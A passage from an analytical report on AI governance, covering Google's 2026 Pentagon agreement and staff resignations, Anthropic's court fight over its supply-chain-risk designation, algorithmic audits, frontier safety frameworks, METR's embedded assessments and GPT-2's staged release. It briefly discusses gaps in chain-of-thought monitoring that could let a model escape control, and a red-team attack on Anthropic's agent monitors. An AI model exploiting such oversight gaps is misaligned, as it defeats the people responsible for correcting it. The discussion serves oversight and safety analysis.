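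Deleting the weapons exclusion probably made it easier for Google to avoid refusing weapons work, but the deletion can't explain the outcome by itself. Google also had no published exclusion when the Maven protest began, yet the protesters got the company to adopt one.

The best-supported explanation is that refusing had become much more dangerous for Google. Leaving Maven had cost it future revenue, but the Pentagon did not try to exclude it from other work. By April 2026, the Pentagon had tried to exclude Anthropic. In a memo to senior colleagues, Turner pointed out that Google held many government contracts and faced antitrust cases, so the administration had several ways to hurt it. Government pressure also helps explain why companies with very different workforces accepted similar terms, though some may have had no objection to them. Once rivals had signed, Google could argue that its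 refusal would achieve little.

The work had also changed. Maven and the drone competition were each a single project with an identifiable military purpose. A licence to use a general model for any lawful purpose covers logistics and office work as well as targeting, and employees may never learn which of these their work has supported.

The Maven protest still affected the negotiations. The New York Times, quoted by Turner, reported in March 2026 that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a contract in 2018. Their concern grew when Google researchers signed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

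### Alex Turner and Sofia Liguori

Turner's campaign began in response to a present harm. In January 2026, Department of Homeland Security officers shot and killed two people, Renée Good and Alex Pretti. Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies within the department, and he wanted it to stop. When the Pentagon began to press AI companies for unrestricted access, he extended the campaign to military contracts.

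He thought a mass petition would have little effect unless someone Google could not easily replace was prepared to leave. He therefore concentrated on Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, and collected about 250 signatures on a request that Dean oppose a deal. Dean had signed a 2018 pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Dean did sign the brief for Anthropic, at Turner's request.

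Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight. It required human control over each use of force and barred the use of AI to profile people who were not already under investigation. A review body of seven senior staff would advise on contracts. Executives could overrule it, but a yearly report to all AI employees would have to disclose this. Hassabis asked two senior policy staff to evaluate the proposal. Turner writes that neither had given him an assessment by the time Google signed.

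Turner left and published his account on 15 July. He had already considered doing safety work elsewhere, but says he would probably have stayed a few more months if Google had refused the deal. Because the contract contained no binding limits, he infers that Dean never threatened to resign. That is a guess, since Dean could have made the threat and still failed to get them. Dean left Google in August, in a reorganisation in which Hassabis also stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). Turner acknowledges that no public information connects Dean's departure with the Pentagon.

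Turner's objection to the deal also includes an argument about extinction. To show that an advanced model is safe, Google would probably have people check its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, for signs of deception. Google's staff can't do this on classified networks, which are cut off from the company, and Turner expects that by default the military won't have people trained to do it either. A model that tried to escape human control would then have weak oversight and access to important people and infrastructure. The argument depends on his assumption about military staffing, which the Pentagon could prove wrong by training its own monitors. Still, it gives existential-safety researchers a reason to oppose the same contract that people concerned about civilian deaths have reason to oppose.

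Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned from Google DeepMind in October over Google's current work for the American and Israeli militaries. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasts her with researchers who had left because AI might one day turn against humanity. She had joined in 2023 and worked on routing power through electrical grids. She began to question her role when she learned about Project Nimbus, under which Google supplies Israel's military with AI tools. She stopped working the day after news of the Pentagon agreement, using sick leave and holiday.

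She wrote in her resignation letter that AI might help decarbonise power grids in a "fantasy world", but that companies were racing to deploy a different kind of AI in a society where it would do more harm than good. She told the BBC that staff feared retaliation, and that her contract in principle barred her from criticising Google for life. She spoke anyway because she did not regard stating facts as criticism.

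According to 王, Google answered that it reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process, which includes compliance with its acceptable-use policy and its AI Principles. It also said that employees could raise concerns safely and that it prohibited retaliation. But Google now applies the 2025 version of those principles, which no longer bars it from building weapons.

At least two other employees resigned over military work. In *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*, Collins (2026) reported in June that a director had quit. Turner identifies the director as René Mayrhofer, who was responsible for Android's security. Andreas Kirsch, a Google DeepMind researcher, left in October. Like Turner, he connected a current contract with a possible future catastrophe, telling the BBC that Google's governance was too weak for military AI and for developing superintelligence safely.

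### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans".

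On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and gave the company until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused a day before the deadline. Over the following week Trump and Hegseth ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and declared the company a supply chain risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that they also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Turner writes that Hegseth later backed down on the wider ban on contractors.

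The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the practical disagreement was over who had the right to decide how Claude could be used. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defended the government's position, arguing that a company may decline military business, but a supplier of essential technology makes operations uncertain if it reserves control over lawful uses. Anthropic argued that it had sold its product on certain terms and that the government was punishing it for keeping to them.

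The government had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation on 26 March and ruled it unlawful on 27 August. She called the government's written justification "slim" and found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., however, refused in April to suspend the other designation. It weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference with military technology "during an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing authorised functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal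 court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

At the hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao had also cited the unpredictability of AI. Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Existential-safety researchers have long cited the same unpredictability as a reason for caution in using AI systems. In this case, the argument helped the government exclude a company that had asked for limits on their use. The argument would apply equally to the models the Pentagon bought from Anthropic's competitors.

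Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he did not give the company the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would rehear the case. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

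### Which limits held, and at what cost

Anthropic did not defend quite the same limits that Google's employees had won.

| | Google's principles, 2018–2025 | Google's agreement, 2026 | Anthropic's terms, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | None whose principal purpose is to injure people | Autonomous weapons "should not" use the system without appropriate human control | No lethal autonomous warfare |
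| Surveillance | None that violates international norms | Domestic mass surveillance "should not" use it without appropriate human control | No mass surveillance of Americans |
| Who can refuse a use | Google | Google has no veto over lawful uses | Anthropic, under its contract |

Anthropic's terms were narrower than Google's old principles. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans but not of people elsewhere, and they allowed the military to use Claude in weapons systems under human control. Maven, in which software flagged images for a human analyst, might well have complied with Anthropic's terms. The employees who wrote the 2018 letter wanted Google to stay out of warfare technology altogether.

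There is no evidence that Anthropic took its limits from Google. Existential-safety organisations also opposed autonomous weapons independently. The pledge that Dean signed in 2018 came from the Future of Life Institute, and more than 5,000 people have signed it. Google's employees deserve credit for the first such limit that a large AI company adopted under public pressure, but people in both communities supported the narrower limit on autonomous weapons.

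Anthropic's refusal shows that people whose main concern is catastrophe will sometimes make large sacrifices to prevent more ordinary abuses of power, but not that they reliably do so. DeepMind's founders had also secured a ban on military use when they sold the company to Google, and two of them, Hassabis and Shane Legg, later signed the weapons pledge. When Hassabis tried to give DeepMind a separate legal structure with a partly independent board, Pichai refused, according to Turner. Amodei could refuse the Pentagon as head of his own company, while Hassabis ran a division of Google, and that difference in control may matter as much as any difference in conviction.

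Organisations outside the labs did not provide the missing support either. Turner asked Stuart Russell, who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, to support Anthropic publicly at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI in February. Russell called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket" from the stage. The association promised its members a poll on a public statement but, by Turner's account, never held it. Its interim director told him that, among other reasons, there was too little time before the deadline, though Google didn't sign for another two months.

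Anthropic's limits have survived as company policy, but the Pentagon can buy from eight other suppliers. Even contractual limits can be hard to check. Turner writes that Amodei still doesn't know what part, if any, Claude played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran.

The limits still have some force as a lab norm. When OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon shortly after Anthropic's refusal, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Nolan reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Google faced less public criticism for terms that experts considered weaker. If the appeals court's ruling stands, any lab that insists on such limits will have to consider that the government may treat it as a security risk.

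## How did audits and safety thresholds become part of lab review?

Google's reviewers judged projects against principles that contained no measurable limits. Algorithmic audits and frontier safety frameworks depend instead on tests. AI ethics researchers developed algorithmic audits, in which someone checks how a system treats different people or whether it meets a stated standard. Existential-safety researchers were the main source of frontier safety frameworks, in which a developer says in advance which dangerous abilities would require it to add safeguards or stop.

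### An audit from outside

The best-known algorithmic audit began when Buolamwini and Gebru found that two standard collections of face photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, about 80% in one and 86% in the other. A program could score well on either collection and still fail on darker-skinned people. They therefore built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women members, and governments had already published the photographs. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point scale that doctors use to assess skin cancer risk.

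In April and May 2017 the researchers ran the portraits through gender classifiers sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They didn't need the companies' cooperation, because any software developer could use the classifiers. The table gives the share of faces each classifier got wrong. The last column comes from a second test the following year.

| Company | Everyone | Lighter-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
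|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

Differences in image quality can't explain the whole gap. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were good and members had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's program classified every man and every lighter-skinned woman there correctly, but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women. All the portraits were easier to classify than ordinary snapshots, so error rates in everyday use were probably higher.

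### What the companies did next

The researchers sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, without naming any of them in the text, and published the names in February 2018. This is much as computer security researchers report software flaws, telling the manufacturer privately and allowing time for a repair before telling the public.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about six months. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. They also tested two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos 22.5%, close to the other three companies' original error rates.

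This pattern suggests that naming the companies worked, and IBM and Microsoft referred to the audit when they announced their updates. The companies did not have the portraits, so they are unlikely to have tuned their programs to this test. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so those two may have improved as well, and no one can know what the three named companies would have done without the publicity.

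IBM also published its own error rate for darker-skinned women, 3.5%, whereas the follow-up found 17%. IBM had counted only the cases in which its program was more than 99% confident. Both figures may be right, but a customer who saw only IBM's would have had a much better impression of the product.

Success on this narrow test did not solve the wider problem. A US government study of 189 face recognition algorithms later found that some wrongly matched two different Asian or African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as two white faces. Matching a face to an identity is a different task from guessing gender, and an error can lead the police to the wrong person.

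### An audit inside the company

Outside auditors usually examine a product after it is on sale, and they can't see its training data or earlier versions. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) proposed that companies also audit their own systems during development. Most of the group, including Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, worked at Google. The group wanted auditors to check each product against the company's published principles, and to work slowly enough to interrupt the industry's usual pace.

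Their procedure has five stages. They illustrated it with two imaginary projects: a smile detector for photo booths and a program that screens families for child abuse.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish the system's purpose and who might suffer from it | A bad smile detector annoys or excludes customers, while a bad screening program could cost a child's life |
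| Mapping | Identify who built each part, interview them, and list possible failures | False alarms could separate families, and autistic people may smile in ways the detector misses |
| Artifact collection | Gather the documents, including model cards and datasheets, and ask for missing ones | The datasheet shows that 78% of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail, then rank each risk by likelihood and severity | Auditors check whether the screening program associates abuse with race or poverty |
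| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and agree on repairs with the engineers | The company retrains the smile detector, and may postpone or cancel the screening program |

Raji and colleagues left open two questions that mattered later. They did not settle how a company should decide which systems deserve a full audit, or how good a result has to be. If auditors find that a program makes more mistakes for one group, its engineers will want to know how close to equal the error rates must be. Safety engineers usually define a tolerable level of risk, and the researchers thought that ethics researchers could develop similar standards, but they did not suggest a figure.

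The paper also acknowledges that internal auditors share an interest with the company they are auditing, which could turn an audit into reputation management. Because both of its example projects were imaginary, the paper can't show how a real company would react when an audit threatened a profitable launch. Google's dispute with Gebru later that year was over a research paper, not an audit, but it showed how little protection an internal critic might have.

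### Dangerous-capability tests and frontier safety frameworks

On the existential-safety side, Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, led the team at the Alignment Research Center that tested whether GPT-4 could replicate itself. In December 2023 the team became a separate nonprofit called METR. Earlier that year, researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center and several universities had made the general case for such tests in *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*. They distinguished dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model is able to cause extreme harm, from evaluations of whether it is inclined to.

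Frontier safety frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger particular commitments, because a test result alone doesn't oblige a company to act. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
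| Name | Responsible Scaling Policy | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Thresholds | AI Safety Levels | Four risk levels, from low to critical | Critical Capability Levels |
| Main risks | Catastrophic misuse, autonomous action | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, autonomous action | Autonomous action, biological attacks, cyberattacks, automated AI research |
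| Response | Stronger safeguards, and a pause if they aren't ready | No release above medium risk and no further development above high risk, after safeguards | A plan for stronger security and limits on use |

Anthropic credited the evaluators who later became METR with originating the broader idea of a responsible scaling policy. Existential-safety researchers therefore have a strong claim to having originated both these frameworks and much of their content. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish similar frameworks.

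Anthropic modelled its levels loosely on biosafety levels, the American system for laboratories that handle microbes. More dangerous organisms require stricter containment, so scientists can study harmless bacteria on an open bench at level 1 but handle Ebola in sealed rooms and pressurised suits at level 4. Anthropic applied the same rule to models. The comparison is imperfect because biologists usually know which organism they are handling, whereas AI developers have to write thresholds for abilities that no model yet has. Google DeepMind later borrowed from computer security, adopting the research institute RAND's levels of protection against model theft.

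None of the three companies credited algorithmic audits when it launched its framework. The simpler explanation for the resemblance between the two traditions is that both borrowed from older safety work. Raji and colleagues took their list of possible failures from aerospace and other engineering, and their record-keeping from makers of medical devices. They also described how American regulators sort medical devices into classes, much like biosafety levels, with controls that get stricter from the lowest class (such as tongue depressors) to the highest (such as brain implants).

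The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy included a promise to pause if the company's safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up the unconditional form of that promise. It now publishes regular Risk Reports, in which it argues that the danger from its models is acceptable.

### From a test to a decision at OpenAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which covers biological weapons among other risks, shows how test results are supposed to reach decision-makers.

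OpenAI's staff begin with automated tests, such as sets of questions on laboratory work, which are easy enough to repeat for many versions of a model. These tests are only a proxy, because a model can answer questions about a virus without being able to guide anyone through making one. If the scores are concerning, OpenAI can use slower methods, such as having experts try to get dangerous help from the model or comparing people who have access to it with people who don't.

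OpenAI then compares the evidence with a threshold. A model has "High" capability if it could give people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could open new routes to severe harm, for example by helping an expert create a highly dangerous new pathogen. Before releasing a High model, OpenAI requires adequate safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, screening conversations with software, and protecting the model against theft. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development.

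An internal Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence on the model's abilities and the safeguards, and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, decides and may reject the recommendation. The board can reverse that decision, and one of its committees oversees the process. Outside testers may contribute evidence but can't overrule anyone. The advisory group can't block a release by withholding its opinion, because management may decide without it.

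OpenAI used this procedure in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks. The company had no definitive proof that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards for High capability as a precaution. Anthropic had made a similar choice two months earlier with Claude Opus 4. These decisions show that a threshold can influence a company before anyone has proved that a model crosses it.

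The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and it must keep its protections stronger than the competitor's. The exception has some logic, since one company's restraint does little good if the same dangerous help is available elsewhere. But it could weaken the framework, because the least careful company can affect how careful the others have to be.

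### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research enough to roughly double the pace of progress, because new abilities could then arrive faster than people can test them or prepare for them. In 2026, Anthropic's use of this threshold became the best-documented example of how difficult such thresholds are to apply.

In its February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the work of the company's entry-level researchers. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work could no longer measure this because the models had reached the top of the scale. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR.

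A survey of 16 people is very weak evidence for such an important conclusion. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random and all 16 had agreed, as many as 17% of its other employees might disagree, at 95% confidence. METR (2026) criticised the survey's size and wording, and cited earlier research showing that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. It also objected that AI could speed up research considerably before it could completely replace any researcher. METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case.

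The August report raised a different problem. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This statement was defensible, but readers could easily have taken it to mean that the threshold was still some way off. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the private version that METR was allowed to read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly have exceeded two. One indicator in the private report implied a figure of 1.97.

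METR then conducted its own investigation, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Its staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August to October, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. They measured progress with an index that combines many benchmarks, and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged overall that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

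Even with an exact figure, whether Anthropic had reached a twofold speedup could depend on whether causes other than AI counted. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before, that share means AI alone has made it about 1.8 times as fast.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant to give early warning. Five days later, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

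Anthropic's policy allows for this because the threshold applies to expected acceleration as well as observed acceleration. The wording also let Anthropic declare the threshold met without accepting METR's suggestion that it might have been met in July. There is no evidence that METR's findings caused the announcement, although it came five days after they appeared.

Companies can also rewrite their thresholds. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that the August report contained more detailed definitions than before. The definition for new biological weapons had narrowed to cover only models that could replace scarce human experts. The commentary predicts that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the lab will probably change the threshold. That may be sensible when the first definition was poor, but it makes the threshold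 less useful to outsiders, who can't rely on one that the company can change whenever it becomes inconvenient.

### Assessors inside the labs

METR's access to Anthropic grew in stages. For a review in October 2025, METR read internal documents, sent written questions and interviewed important employees. In March 2026, it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's own AI agents. The exercise uncovered several new weaknesses, according to METR's list of publications. An outsider with access only to the finished product would probably not have found them.

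In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators "employee-like" access and compared them to the officials who supervise banks from inside. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun work on these terms. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wanted outsiders to examine the evidence and report their conclusions. It was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, though its other evaluators had less access and more limited rights to publish.

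Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasised that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. However, it can require redactions, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out. METR may tell readers that Anthropic has removed something and whether a conclusion depended on it.

The first big test of these terms was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely give its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could accelerate other developers. METR published a table describing what it could and could not discuss.

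This reason fits Anthropic's concern about a race, but it also fits an ordinary wish to keep secrets from competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered. The redactions are especially awkward because, as METR acknowledged, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might reasonably have disagreed with METR's interpretation, but readers can't see the evidence and have to trust METR's judgement.

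OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement in November. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it announced agreements with METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; and Transluce and Goodfire, which develop methods for understanding how models behave and work internally. Each investigates an agreed area and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. Having four assessors gives OpenAI less scope to depend on one friendly organisation, but each may see only part of the evidence.

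The most forceful criticism, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), came before METR's autumn reports and argued that METR was too close to Anthropic, too small and too easy to remove. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR had about 35 employees, while Anthropic had thousands. It takes no payment from the labs but accepts free use of their models, which is worth money. Gyges also traced some of METR's funding indirectly to Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.

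METR's conduct answers part of this criticism. It rejected the reasoning in one of Anthropic's reports, questioned a statement in the next, and told readers how much evidence Anthropic had withheld, which an organisation that only wanted to please its host would hardly have done. But the comparison with bank supervisors remains weak. METR works at Anthropic with the company's permission and its only real power is to publish, whereas bank supervisors can impose penalties and the bank can't dismiss them.

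The AI Now Institute describes a classification of audits from a paper by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini. A company's own staff carry out first-party audits, contractors carry out second-party audits, and people with no contractual relationship to the company carry out third-party audits. The embedded assessors fall somewhere between the last two. They depend on an agreement with the company they assess, although METR is not paid as a contractor would be. The audit of face classifiers was clearly third-party, and its auditors had more independence than embedded assessors but less access.

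### Who has a say in each kind of review

The differences between these reviews are mostly about power, as the table shows.

| | Outside audit | Internal audit, as proposed in 2020 | Frontier safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the test? | Independent researchers | The company's audit team, using the company's principles | The developer, sometimes with outside evaluators |
| Who sees the results? | The companies first, then everyone | Management and the product team | Management and the board, then the public in edited form |
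| What happens on failure? | Bad publicity, with no duty to act | A repair plan, or the company may cancel the project | Stronger safeguards, a restricted release or a halt |
| Do affected people have a voice? | The test includes them, but nobody asks their opinion | They should take part in the ethical review | They have no formal role |

Frontier safety frameworks are more specific than either kind of audit about what should happen after a failure, which is their main advantage. However, the developer usually writes the test, sets the threshold and decides whether the model has crossed it. The outside audit had no authority, but the companies could not choose the photographs or edit the results, and other researchers could repeat the audit. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, similarly said of the new assessors that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside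 access, according to EconoTimes.

Raji and colleagues considered it essential to include marginalised groups in an ethical review, because their experience can reveal assumptions that engineers don't notice. A developer testing a model for biological weapons risks can't easily include the people affected, because everyone is a possible victim and publishing a detailed test might help an attacker.

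Secrecy may be necessary for the test itself, but much less so for the threshold. A virologist can estimate how much a model would help someone trying to make a weapon, but has no special authority to decide how much added pandemic risk is worth accepting in exchange for a better model. A company could consult the public about that tradeoff without revealing anything dangerous.

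## Who established the practice of delaying or restricting a release?

Withholding a language model became controversial in February 2019, when OpenAI released a small version of GPT-2 but not the larger ones. The staff who made that decision had close ties to existential-safety research, but they took the idea of delaying release largely from computer security. AI ethics researchers developed a different approach, in which anyone may download a model but must accept limits on its use. Labs largely stopped withholding models after 2019. But in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all limited new models to selected users, mainly because the models had become very good at finding ways to break into computer systems.

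### Before GPT-2

Computer security researchers who find a flaw warn the manufacturer and wait before telling the public. The delay is a compromise, because immediate publication would help attackers but a manufacturer with no deadline may do nothing. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2018, brought the practice of delaying or restricting releases into the debate about AI. Its 26 authors examined how criminals, propagandists and hostile states might use the technology. The lead author, Miles Brundage, worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. His co-authors included Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI and Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics researcher.

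Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, lists four main recommendations from Brundage and his colleagues. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. Researchers should take the harmful uses of their own work seriously and warn the people concerned. The field should adopt good practices from more experienced fields, such as computer security, and bring more kinds of experts into the discussion. The group also suggested assessing some research for risks before publication and sharing it only with selected people.

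In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter with a similar message. OpenAI expected that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research in future, though it would share more of its safety and policy work. The charter contained no procedure for deciding what to withhold.

Brundage soon moved to OpenAI and, according to Howard, was heavily involved in the decision about GPT-2. The practice is unusually easy to trace because he helped write the recommendations and then helped apply them within about a year.

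Like OpenAI, Google limited what it released. Its internal reviewers had let researchers publish a paper on copying voices but refused to release the code, so a company could arrive at the same practice through internal review with little involvement from existential-safety researchers.

### The four releases of GPT-2

GPT-2 could continue almost any opening sentence with several paragraphs of fluent text. OpenAI said it was withholding the full model because people might use large language models to generate "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

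The versions differed in their number of parameters, the values a model adjusts during training. More parameters generally made the text more convincing.

| 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A paper, and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples of GPT-2's output and a simple way to detect them |
| August | 774 million | An interim report and a model agreement for sharing unreleased models |
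| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector and a final report |

It is unclear whether OpenAI planned this sequence from the start or first refused to release the model and worked out the stages later. In November OpenAI called it "our original staged release plan", but The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* says the company revised its position in May and only then began a staged release. Howard, writing on 15 February, also understood that OpenAI had decided not to release the model.

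OpenAI said in August that it had given four outside groups access to the full GPT-2 model between releases. Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's text, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how terrorists and extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect text from versions of GPT-2 trained further on specialised material.

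In one Cornell experiment, 72% of people found GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist might. OpenAI said the results made it more cautious about releasing language models, but released the 774-million-parameter version in the same announcement.

The Cornell researchers later removed the human selection and asked people to rate the text's credibility out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. This reasoning is weak because it compares each version only with the one before. A lab could release a very dangerous model in steps that each looked harmless, unless it also set a limit on the total increase.

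The Middlebury researchers trained copies of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and found that the copies could produce consistent propaganda for each ideology. An existing detector missed most of this text, but it almost never flagged human writing as machine-written. Even one or two flagged posts in a hundred from the same source would therefore be grounds for suspicion.

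OpenAI's own detectors also had limits. When GPT-2 could pick any word at each step, a simple detector was 88% accurate on text from the smallest version and 74% on text from the largest. When GPT-2 could pick only from the 40 most likely words, the figures rose to 97% and 93%. The detector that OpenAI published in November was about 95% accurate. The company thought a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy, because a website has to check so much innocent material. A detector that is wrong about 5% of human writing will falsely flag 50,000 of every million human-written posts, compared with 100 at 99.99% accuracy.

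By November OpenAI had found people discussing whether GPT-2 could help with spam and phishing, but no strong evidence that anyone had misused it. This is useful evidence about the versions that were already public, some of them for months, but weaker evidence about the full model, which only OpenAI and its partners had been able to use. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

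### Misuse, bias and the people who studied them

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the experiment, covered bias as well as misuse. The report found that GPT-2 strongly associated "criminal" with men and "God" with Christianity. It also said that there were no standard methods for analysing bias in such models, and "no unbiased researchers". The model card included these findings, along with advice to users.

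Irene Solaiman, the lead author, worked on policy at OpenAI and later became head of policy at Hugging Face. Brundage had come from the Future of Humanity Institute, Clark from journalism and Amanda Askell from philosophy. The other authors included Jeff Wu, the engineer who had added the first warnings to GPT-2's README; Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell; and three researchers from the terrorism centre.

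The group's acknowledgements are just as mixed. The group thanked Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy and Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and also Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, and the security specialist Adam Shostack. In its work on bias, it cited research by Bryson and by Emily Bender. Existential-safety researchers therefore have a good claim to credit for the adoption of staged release, but its content came from several fields.

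Bias was one of OpenAI's reasons for delaying the release, but it seems to have had less influence on when the delay ended. OpenAI explained how the credibility scores made it more willing to release the full model. It did not similarly describe a bias result that would have made it wait longer.

### What the critics said

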